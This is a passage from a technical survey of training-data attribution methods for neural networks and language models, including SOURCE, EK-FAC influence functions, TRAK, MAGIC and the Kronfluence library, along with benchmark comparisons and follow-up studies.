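SOURCE had several rivals besides influence functions, which used the EK-FAC approximation:

- **Representation similarity** compares the network's last hidden activations for the query and the training example.
- **TracIn** multiplies the query gradient by the training gradient at each checkpoint, weights the product by the learning rate and adds up the results. It does not use the Hessian.
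- **TRAK** compresses gradients with a random projection, applies a formula similar to an influence function to the compressed gradients, and usually averages over many models.
- **Downsampling** retrains the model on hundreds of random subsets and compares the average result with and without each example.
- **HYDRA** is the unrolling method, described earlier, that sets every Hessian to zero.

The most complete comparison uses FashionMNIST and a small network trained on about a tenth of the images. The single-model scores use one training run, and the others combine ten models, or 512 for downsampling. The 95 percent confidence intervals extend at most 0.03 on either side of the scores.

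| Method | LDS, one model | LDS, several models |
|---|---|---|
| Representation similarity | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| TRAK | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| HYDRA | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| TracIn | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Downsampling | – | 0.11 |
| Influence functions | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| SOURCE, averaged parameters | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| SOURCE | 0.46 | 0.53 |

SOURCE with one model did as well as influence functions with ten. SOURCE needs about six times the computation of one influence function in this test, whereas the ten-model average needs ten training runs and ten influence computations. The faster variant with averaged parameters kept most of the advantage with about half the computation. TracIn and HYDRA don't use curvature and scored well below influence functions, which suggests that the Hessian matters. But a correlation of 0.46 means the predicted ranks account for only about a fifth of the variance in the measured ones.

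SOURCE also had the highest single-model score on the other tasks, which included text classification with BERT and language modeling with GPT-2. It missed the top LDS only on CIFAR-10 with ten models, and it still did best in the removal test there. Both results can hold because the LDS depends on the scores of all the examples, while the removal test depends only on the few with the highest scores. The CIFAR-10 network was also convolutional, and EK-FAC is less accurate for convolutional layers.

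Some of SOURCE's advantage over influence functions may come from damping, which anyone can add to an influence function, rather than from following the training run. Bae and colleagues gave influence functions a damping of only $10^{-8}$, to be consistent with TRAK, which uses none. For the FashionMNIST run, SOURCE with a single segment implies a damping of roughly 0.002, about 200,000 times as much. Damping is probably not the whole explanation, though, since three segments usually scored higher than one.

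### Early stopping and two-stage training

Two further groups of tests covered situations the researchers designed SOURCE to handle. In the first, they trained networks for only three epochs on FashionMNIST with 30 percent of the labels reassigned at random, and on a concrete-strength dataset with 30 percent of the target values replaced by noise. Stopping early kept the networks from fitting the corrupted examples. Bae and colleagues report that influence functions, which had beaten TracIn on the fully trained models, scored below it on both tasks, and that SOURCE scored highest.

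This fits the earlier account of early stopping, since an influence function with almost no damping overestimates the shifts in flat directions. TracIn doesn't use an inverse Hessian, so it avoids that error.

The second group used two training stages, with a different dataset in each:

| Dataset | First stage | Second stage | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| RotatedMNIST (handwritten digits) | Rotated by 0, 15, 45 and 60 degrees, 20 epochs | Rotated by 30 degrees, 10 epochs | Three-layer perceptron |
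| PACS (images in four styles) | Cartoons, photos and sketches, 30 epochs | Art paintings, 10 epochs | ResNet-50 |

The queries came from the second dataset, and the task was to attribute the final model's behavior to examples from the first. For example, the researchers asked which digits rotated by 45 degrees still affected how the model classified a digit rotated by 30 degrees. SOURCE treated each stage as a segment and computed scores only for the first segment. Influence functions and TRAK can't separate the stages, so the researchers pooled both datasets for these methods.

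SOURCE did well in both groups of settings, and typically beat its rivals even when it used one model and they used ten. Its lead in the removal test was also larger in these settings than on fully trained models. These results are the strongest evidence that following the training run helps, although the damping problem affects these comparisons too. A well-damped influence function would have been a fairer rival in the two-stage tests.

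### From small networks to language models

The networks in these tests had between 560,000 and 120 million parameters. The largest model in the 2023 influence function study was more than 400 times bigger than the largest of these. Bae and colleagues chose tasks that took less than 20 minutes to train, because measuring the true effects for one task could still take up to 210 hours of computation.

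Neither two-stage test involved a language model, and the tests of BERT and GPT-2 covered only the fine-tuning data. Switching from four rotation angles to a fifth is also a much milder change than switching from pretraining on web text to fine-tuning on examples of helpful answers. To test attribution to pretraining, researchers would have to remove pretraining documents, repeat both stages and measure the fine-tuned model.

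The LDS also tests the removal of random halves of the training data, which leaves about half of the examples of any common type in a large dataset. A developer is more likely to want to remove a whole category, such as every story about a machine that resists being shut down. If a model can learn the same thing from many documents, removing one may change little, while removing all of them may change a lot. Adding up individual scores can miss this. The removal test is closer to the practical case because it deletes related examples together, but it only records whether a classification flips.

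A rank correlation also ignores the size of the effects, so a method could rank the subsets correctly and still predict changes ten times too large. Bae and colleagues caution that better predictions of retraining may not improve performance on practical tasks such as finding mislabeled examples.

### A more accurate inverse

The experiments with ASTRA, the solver by Wang and colleagues that refines EK-FAC's approximate inverse, offer a partial answer to the damping problem. For an influence function, the solver looks for the vector $x = (\mathbf{G}+\lambda\mathbf{I})^{-1}\nabla f$ by repeating the update

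$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \alpha\,(\mathbf{P}+\tilde\lambda\mathbf{I})^{-1}\big[(\tilde{\mathbf{G}}_k+\lambda\mathbf{I})\,x_k - \nabla f\big].$$

The bracketed term is the remaining error, which the solver estimates from a random batch without EK-FAC's simplifying assumptions. The EK-FAC approximation, $\mathbf{P}$, turns that error into a correction. Its damping is $\tilde\lambda$. If the solver starts from zero with a step size $\alpha$ of 1 and $\tilde\lambda=\lambda$, the first update gives exactly the EK-FAC answer, and later updates improve on it. SOURCE involves a similar calculation for every segment, so the solver runs once per segment.

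Wang and colleagues measured LDS on random halves of the data, as before, but gave influence functions the damping that SOURCE implies. Influence functions computed with ASTRA scored around 0.5 in many settings, and averaging over several models often raised this to 0.6. On CIFAR-10, the averaged influence functions scored 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC.

An influence function with suitable damping and an accurate inverse can score about as well on FashionMNIST as SOURCE first did. This makes it more likely that part of SOURCE's original lead on fully trained models came from damping and errors in the curvature estimate. The case for SOURCE in two-stage training remains, because an influence function doesn't account for the order of the data, even with a better inverse.

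### Exact differentiation

MAGIC, which differentiates through every training step exactly, has much higher reported scores. Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1 percent of the training data and compared the predicted and actual test losses. The LDS was 0.96 for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, where the best existing method they tested reached about 0.25. It was 0.97 for instruction tuning of Gemma-2B, where the other methods did no better than chance. The tuning used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes in loss, while the predictions of TRAK and EK-FAC were off by at least a factor of ten.

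MAGIC's 0.96 and SOURCE's 0.46 are not directly comparable, because the tests differ in two ways. The first is the amount of data removed. MAGIC extrapolates linearly from the full dataset, and its accuracy declines as more data is removed, for example 20 percent. SOURCE's main tests removed half.

The second is randomness. Because MAGIC's setting fixes the training run, each subset had a single correct result. Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected error of a prediction $\hat f$ into two parts:

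$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(f).$$

The second part comes from random differences between training runs, and no attribution method can reduce it. Fixing the run sets it to zero. This puts TRAK and EK-FAC at a disadvantage, because they are designed to predict an average over runs. SOURCE, which the comparison did not include, would face the same disadvantage.

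MAGIC's accuracy requires a lot of computation, three to five times as much for each query as for training the model. For a single query on CIFAR-10, MAGIC was still 20 to 100 times faster than TRAK or EK-FAC, but its computation grows in proportion to the number of queries, while theirs hardly grows. If training does not respond smoothly to changes in the data, Ilyas and Engstrom suggest treating the state after a few hundred steps as the starting point. That usually solves the problem, but MAGIC then can't attribute anything to the data used in those first steps.

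The documentation of Bergson, an attribution library, gives a broader ranking, based on how well each method's predictions correlate with the results of retraining after groups of examples are removed. The correlation is above 0.9 for MAGIC "in well-behaved settings", and about 0.1 to 0.5 for EK-FAC and TrackStar, another efficient method. The efficient methods take about as much computation as one or two training runs. This is hard to reconcile with the speeds that Ilyas and Engstrom measured, so the amount of computation must depend heavily on the model and the implementation. Bergson's page *SOURCE (Approximate Unrolling)* describes SOURCE as somewhat more accurate than single-checkpoint influence functions and somewhat less accurate than MAGIC. It gives no scores for SOURCE, so the ranking can help in choosing a method but is weak evidence of how large the differences are.

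### An influence function for two stages

In *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) address the case missing from SOURCE's tests, a language model that is pretrained and then fine-tuned. The ordinary influence formula fails for the fine-tuned model if fine-tuning replaces the output layer, for instance to turn a text generator into a classifier, because the pretraining loss is then undefined for the final model.

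Their method treats fine-tuning as a search for a good solution near the pretrained parameters $\theta^{\text{pt}}$. It minimizes the fine-tuning loss plus a penalty, $\frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^{\text{pt}}\rVert^2$, for moving away from them. The influence of a pretraining document $z_m$ on the fine-tuned model is then

$$\nabla_\theta f(z_q,\theta^{\text{ft}})^\top\,(\mathbf{H}_{\text{ft}}+\alpha\mathbf{I})^{-1}\,\mathbf{H}_{\text{pt}}^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{pt}}(z_m,\theta^{\text{pt}}).$$

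The right-hand inverse estimates how the document shifted the pretrained parameters, and the left-hand inverse estimates how much of that shift remains after fine-tuning. In a direction with fine-tuning curvature $\sigma$, the remaining share is $\alpha/(\sigma+\alpha)$. The formula with the two inverses omits the constant $\alpha$ in this numerator, which does not affect the ranking of documents. SOURCE uses $\exp(-\eta K\sigma)$ for the share instead. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and the three curvatures from the earlier worked example, the shares are about 1, 50 and 91 percent, versus about 0, 37 and 90 percent for SOURCE. The two methods therefore largely agree about which directions preserve the effects of pretraining.

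Bao and colleagues use only the parameters at the end of each stage, so their method, unlike SOURCE, doesn't need intermediate checkpoints or a record of learning rates. But the user has to choose $\alpha$, and the formula assumes that pretraining reached an optimum, an assumption that SOURCE was designed to avoid. To save computation, they score only documents similar in meaning to the query. Like the keyword filter in the 2023 study, this can miss influential documents on other subjects.

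They applied the method to dolly-v2-3b, a public instruction-tuned model with about three billion parameters, and used the top-ranked pretraining documents to interpret its answers. On a fact-tracing benchmark, which checks whether a method can find the training documents that support a fact, their formula outperformed the single-stage influence function from 2023. But a document can state a fact without being the reason the model learned it, especially if thousands of other documents state it too. Fact tracing therefore can't replace a test in which researchers remove the documents, repeat both stages of training and see whether the answer changes.

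## Kronfluence and the studies made with it

Kronfluence, a library led by Juhan Bae, uses EK-FAC to compute influence scores for models written in PyTorch, a widely used framework for neural networks. Researchers can use it instead of programming EK-FAC themselves.

The user supplies a trained model, the training data, the queries and a task. The task is a short piece of code with two functions. One computes the training loss, and the other computes the quantity to explain, such as the loss on a test example or the log probability of an answer. The library's own description, *Kronfluence* (2024), illustrates the procedure with a small network that classifies the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset. Four linear layers turn the 784 pixels of an image into scores for the ten digits. The network has about 2.9 million parameters. The computation has four steps:

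1. **Wrap the model.** The library finds the layers it supports and makes them record their inputs and the gradients of their outputs.
2. **Fit the factors.** The first pass over the training images collects each layer's covariance matrices, and the second re-estimates the eigenvalues. For this network, the eigenvectors and eigenvalues come to about 10 million numbers, which the library saves to disk for later use.
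3. **Prepare the queries.** For a batch of up to 1,024 queries, it computes the gradients of the quantity to explain and multiplies them by the damped inverse.
4. **Score the training data.** It goes through the training images again, computes the gradient of each one and takes its inner product with every prepared query in the batch.

The result is a table with a row for each query and a column for each training example. If the scores explain the loss on a query image, a positive score means that removing the training image should raise that loss, so the training image helped. The published code also uses MNIST's 60,000 training images as the queries, which would produce 3.6 billion scores. Using the 10,000 test images, which is more usual, would produce 600 million, and step 4 would take ten passes over the training data, one per batch of queries.

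Fitting is also partly random, so two fits of the same model can differ. For a classification loss, the Gauss–Newton Hessian is an average over labels drawn from the model's own predictions, so the library samples labels in step 2 instead of using the true ones.

### What the library added

Kronfluence supports linear layers and two-dimensional convolutional layers. This covers most of a transformer, because the trainable parts of its MLP and attention layers are mainly linear layers. The 2023 study scored only the MLP layers. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs Through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) used Kronfluence for both the MLP and attention layers, leaving out the embeddings, the output head and the normalization parameters.

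For large models, the library can divide the data among several GPUs or split the model between them. It can also use lower-precision arithmetic and save memory by recomputing activations when needed. According to its description, it can handle models the size of Llama 3 8B.

Kronfluence's main addition to the 2023 study is public code for suitable PyTorch models. The project also released the results of retraining GPT-2 on 100 random halves of WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. Other researchers can use these results, as Heo and colleagues did, to compute an LDS without retraining the model themselves.

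An early description of *Kronfluence* names Bae, Omkar Dige and Adil Asif as the main contributors. The July 2024 version credits Dige with work on profiling and the multi-GPU tools, and Asif with advice on structuring those tools. Neither version lists Grosse as a contributor. His documented connection is to the method, since both refer readers to the 2023 paper for an explanation of it.

The library has an Apache 2.0 license, which allows commercial use and modification. The PyPI page for version 0.0.2 had a warning that there was no stable release yet, but Libraries.io, an index of software packages, lists version 1.0.1.

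### Where to find the code for SOURCE

In the SOURCE paper, Bae and colleagues promised to release their code in the Kronfluence repository. However, the July 2024 description of Kronfluence covers only influence functions with K-FAC or EK-FAC and does not mention SOURCE.

*Simple Influence*, a separate library in Bae's GitHub account, includes an implementation. It is a lightweight package for trying out attribution methods, and also has influence functions with EK-FAC, TracIn, two similarity measures and an interface to TRAK. As with Kronfluence, the user mainly has to write a task.

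Bergson, the library from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, has its own implementation of SOURCE. It comes with an example configuration for Pythia, a family of open language models published with checkpoints from throughout pretraining, so people who did not train these models can run SOURCE on their pretraining. Bergson also computes influence functions and offers several Hessian approximations for them, including K-FAC and EK-FAC.

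### Removing and rewriting influential examples

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, used Kronfluence to study how language models learn a grammatical rule from sentences that do not directly show it. They trained five models of about 67 million parameters on about 2.4 million sentences from English Wikipedia. They tested the models on pairs such as "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" and the same sentence with "herself", where the model should give the grammatical version a higher probability. Accuracy on such pairs changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so they used a smooth loss based on the difference between the two sentences' log probabilities.

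For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, the researchers set aside the sentences that directly showed the rule, removed the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences and retrained the model. They compared this with removing random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy on new pairs by a median of about 12 percentage points more than removing random ones, and the drop was larger for every phenomenon and in all five models. Removing one phenomenon's influential sentences lowered accuracy on the others by a median of only 0.3 points, so the method had not simply found sentences that help with every phenomenon.

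Accuracy generally dropped most on phenomena that the models had not learned well. On one, accuracy was 31 percent before any data was removed, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Even so, the results were consistent across phenomena and models, which makes them good evidence that influence scores can find data that matters to a small model trained from scratch.

Three further studies examine the same kind of scores, though not necessarily computed with Kronfluence. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used EK-FAC to find fine-tuning examples that affect whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. One high-scoring example was a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, with a response explaining that a fictional character has none.

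The researchers retrained four open models with between one and seven billion parameters, each time changing 2.5 percent of the fine-tuning data. Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to those predicted. Rewriting the responses in those examples worked much better. The models declined to answer more often when the new responses declined, and less often when the new responses gave answers. Both effects were larger than those of rewriting random examples.

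Luo and colleagues conclude that the scores identify good places to intervene, even if changing the examples' weights does not reveal this. Their conclusion is useful to developers, but it doesn't support the formula, which predicts only the effect of changing an example's weight.

A likely reason removal worked for Dai and colleagues is that their models learned everything from the data under study. The models that Luo's team fine-tuned may already have learned from pretraining when to decline, so deleting a few examples made little difference. The amount of data removed does not explain the different results, because the 60,000 sentences in Dai's study were also about 2.5 percent of the corpus.

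### Comparing influence with text similarity and known sources

Influence scores require far more computation than a text search. *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues, 2026) scored 100,000 training documents with EK-FAC for each of 100 queries. Each query took an hour on 16 GPUs for OLMo2-1B, an open model with about one billion parameters. The paper compared the influence rankings with those of BM25, a standard search formula that counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight.

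On average, the two methods shared 11 of their top 100 documents, compared with 0.1 expected by chance. Comparing gradients without the Hessian reduced the overlap to about one document. For one query, about opening locked doors, the third-best text match was an irrelevant document about Scrum, a project management method, which the influence function ranked 9,772nd.

The researchers suggest using text search to select candidates and then ranking those by influence. This would save a lot of computation, but they found only 28 percent of the 100 most influential documents among the 1,000 best text matches, so a filter that kept 1,000 documents would miss most of the top 100.

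Anders's team considered retraining infeasible, so their comparison measures only how much the methods agree. The grammar study offers some evidence about which method is right, since removing the sentences that BM25 ranked highest lowered accuracy less than removing the influential ones.

In *Test of Time* (2025), Zhang, Dev and colleagues used influence functions to study benchmark contamination, in which a model does well on a test because the material was in its training data. A common check is whether accuracy falls on questions based on material published after the training cutoff. The researchers had a language model write 1,643 questions from mathematics and physics papers, and found no such fall across eight models, with accuracy about two points higher after the cutoff on average. But when they made fill-in-the-blank questions directly from the abstracts, accuracy mostly fell after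 the cutoff, by roughly one to five points.

They then looked at papers known to be in a model's training data. For the fill-in-the-blank questions, the source papers were among the most influential documents, but for the rewritten questions they were much harder to find. This supports the explanation that rewriting hides the link to the memorized text. However, like fact tracing, checking whether a method finds a known source can't replace retraining.

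### Unstable scores and a Bayesian alternative

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, propose a method that does not need an inverse Hessian. They start from the trained parameters and take many noisy training steps, with a pull back toward the starting point. At each step, they record the losses on the training examples and the queries. The influence of example $z_m$ on query $z_q$ is

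$$-\operatorname{Cov}_\gamma\big(\mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta),\,\mathcal{L}(z_q,\theta)\big),$$

where $\gamma$ is the strength of the pull. If the two losses tend to rise and fall together, giving the training example more weight should lower the loss on the query. When the loss surface is close to a simple bowl, the main term of this covariance is the ordinary damped influence function, with $\gamma$ as the damping.

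The researchers used Kronfluence for the comparison with EK-FAC. In one query, taken from the 2023 study, an assistant describes its objective function as helping humans. For the Pythia-2.8B model, neither method's top three training sequences had an obvious connection to this query. Rerunning EK-FAC with the same settings sometimes gave different results.

The first problem may have arisen simply because there was nothing relevant to find. The search covered only 400 sequences, far fewer than in the 2023 study. Kreer and colleagues themselves mention the small number of candidates and the modest size of the model.

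They attribute the changing results to the labels that the library samples when it fits the factors. Their use of Kronfluence's memory-saving mode, which stores gradients and curvature estimates as 16-bit numbers, may also have contributed. They did not test the two possible causes separately or report how much the scores changed. Users can check for this problem by fitting the factors more than once and comparing the rankings.

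The team also ran retraining tests. On CIFAR-10, the two methods had similar LDS values, but these varied a lot when the team repeated the whole experiment with new random seeds. The researchers suggest that either the LDS is unreliable or influence functions miss the true effects of the data. The variation could also come from noise, since they trained only one model per subset.

They also fine-tuned Pythia-14M, with 14 million parameters, on Wikipedia text. EK-FAC scored 0.22, comparing gradients without the Hessian scored 0.20, and the Bayesian method scored 0.11. The curvature estimate added very little in this test.

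On CIFAR-10, EK-FAC took about a fifth as long as the Bayesian method. But on the largest Pythia models, with 400 sequences and 18 queries, the Bayesian method was about 100 times faster, mostly because EK-FAC first had to fit its factors on a million sequences. That fitting is worthwhile only if there are many queries.

### Storing gradients instead of recomputing them

Even after the fit, Kronfluence has to recompute the training gradients for every new batch of queries. Storing them would avoid this, but one gradient for a model with eight billion parameters takes 16 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. Several newer methods therefore compress the gradients and save them once, so handling a new query only requires computing its gradient and searching the stored ones.

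Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), including Bae and Grosse, introduced one such method, LoGra, in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* The usual approach computes the full gradient and multiplies it by a very large random matrix. LoGra instead shrinks the input activations $a_t$ and output gradients $s_t$ of each token $t$ before multiplying them and adding up the products:

$$\mathbf{P}g = \sum_t (\mathbf{P}_{\text{in}}\,a_t)\otimes(\mathbf{P}_{\text{out}}\,s_t).$$

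A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has a gradient with about 17 million entries. If LoGra shrinks each vector to 64 numbers, the stored gradient has only 4,096 entries, and the full gradient never has to be computed. On Llama 3 8B and a dataset of one billion tokens, LoGra processed data up to 6,500 times faster than EK-FAC and used a fifth of the GPU memory. Kronfluence's description recommends LoGra's software, LogIX, as an alternative for larger models or many queries.

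Choe and colleagues argue that compression should lose little because damping already gives low weight to directions with small eigenvalues. But tests by Wang and colleagues suggest that those directions also carry useful signal.

In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) also found that, for a given amount of storage, they could predict retraining better by keeping more directions than by storing each gradient more exactly. They store each layer's compressed gradient as the product of a column and a row, which reduces 4,096 numbers to 128 in the example above. In a test with GPT-2, LoGra took 211 seconds to score 233,000 training examples for 1,000 queries, and 96 percent of that time was spent loading gradients. LoRIF took 7 seconds. The researchers applied it to models with up to 70 billion parameters.

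Heo and colleagues go further and store only the sign of each number, plus one scale factor per layer. They choose the directions with EK-FAC factors from Kronfluence, then refine them using the training gradients. For a model with 32 billion parameters, this reduces a gradient from 62 gigabytes to about 116 kilobytes. The method also needs 481 gigabytes of shared matrices, so it is mainly useful for very large datasets.

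On GPT-2, their method predicted the results of retraining better than LoGra and LoRIF did with 16 times as much storage. Retraining the larger models would have taken too much compute, so the researchers measured how closely the compressed scores matched EK-FAC's ranking of 1,000 examples. In the GPT-2 tests, closer agreement with EK-FAC usually went with better predictions of retraining. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the comparison shows that compression preserves much of EK-FAC's ranking, but it doesn't establish that the ranking is correct.
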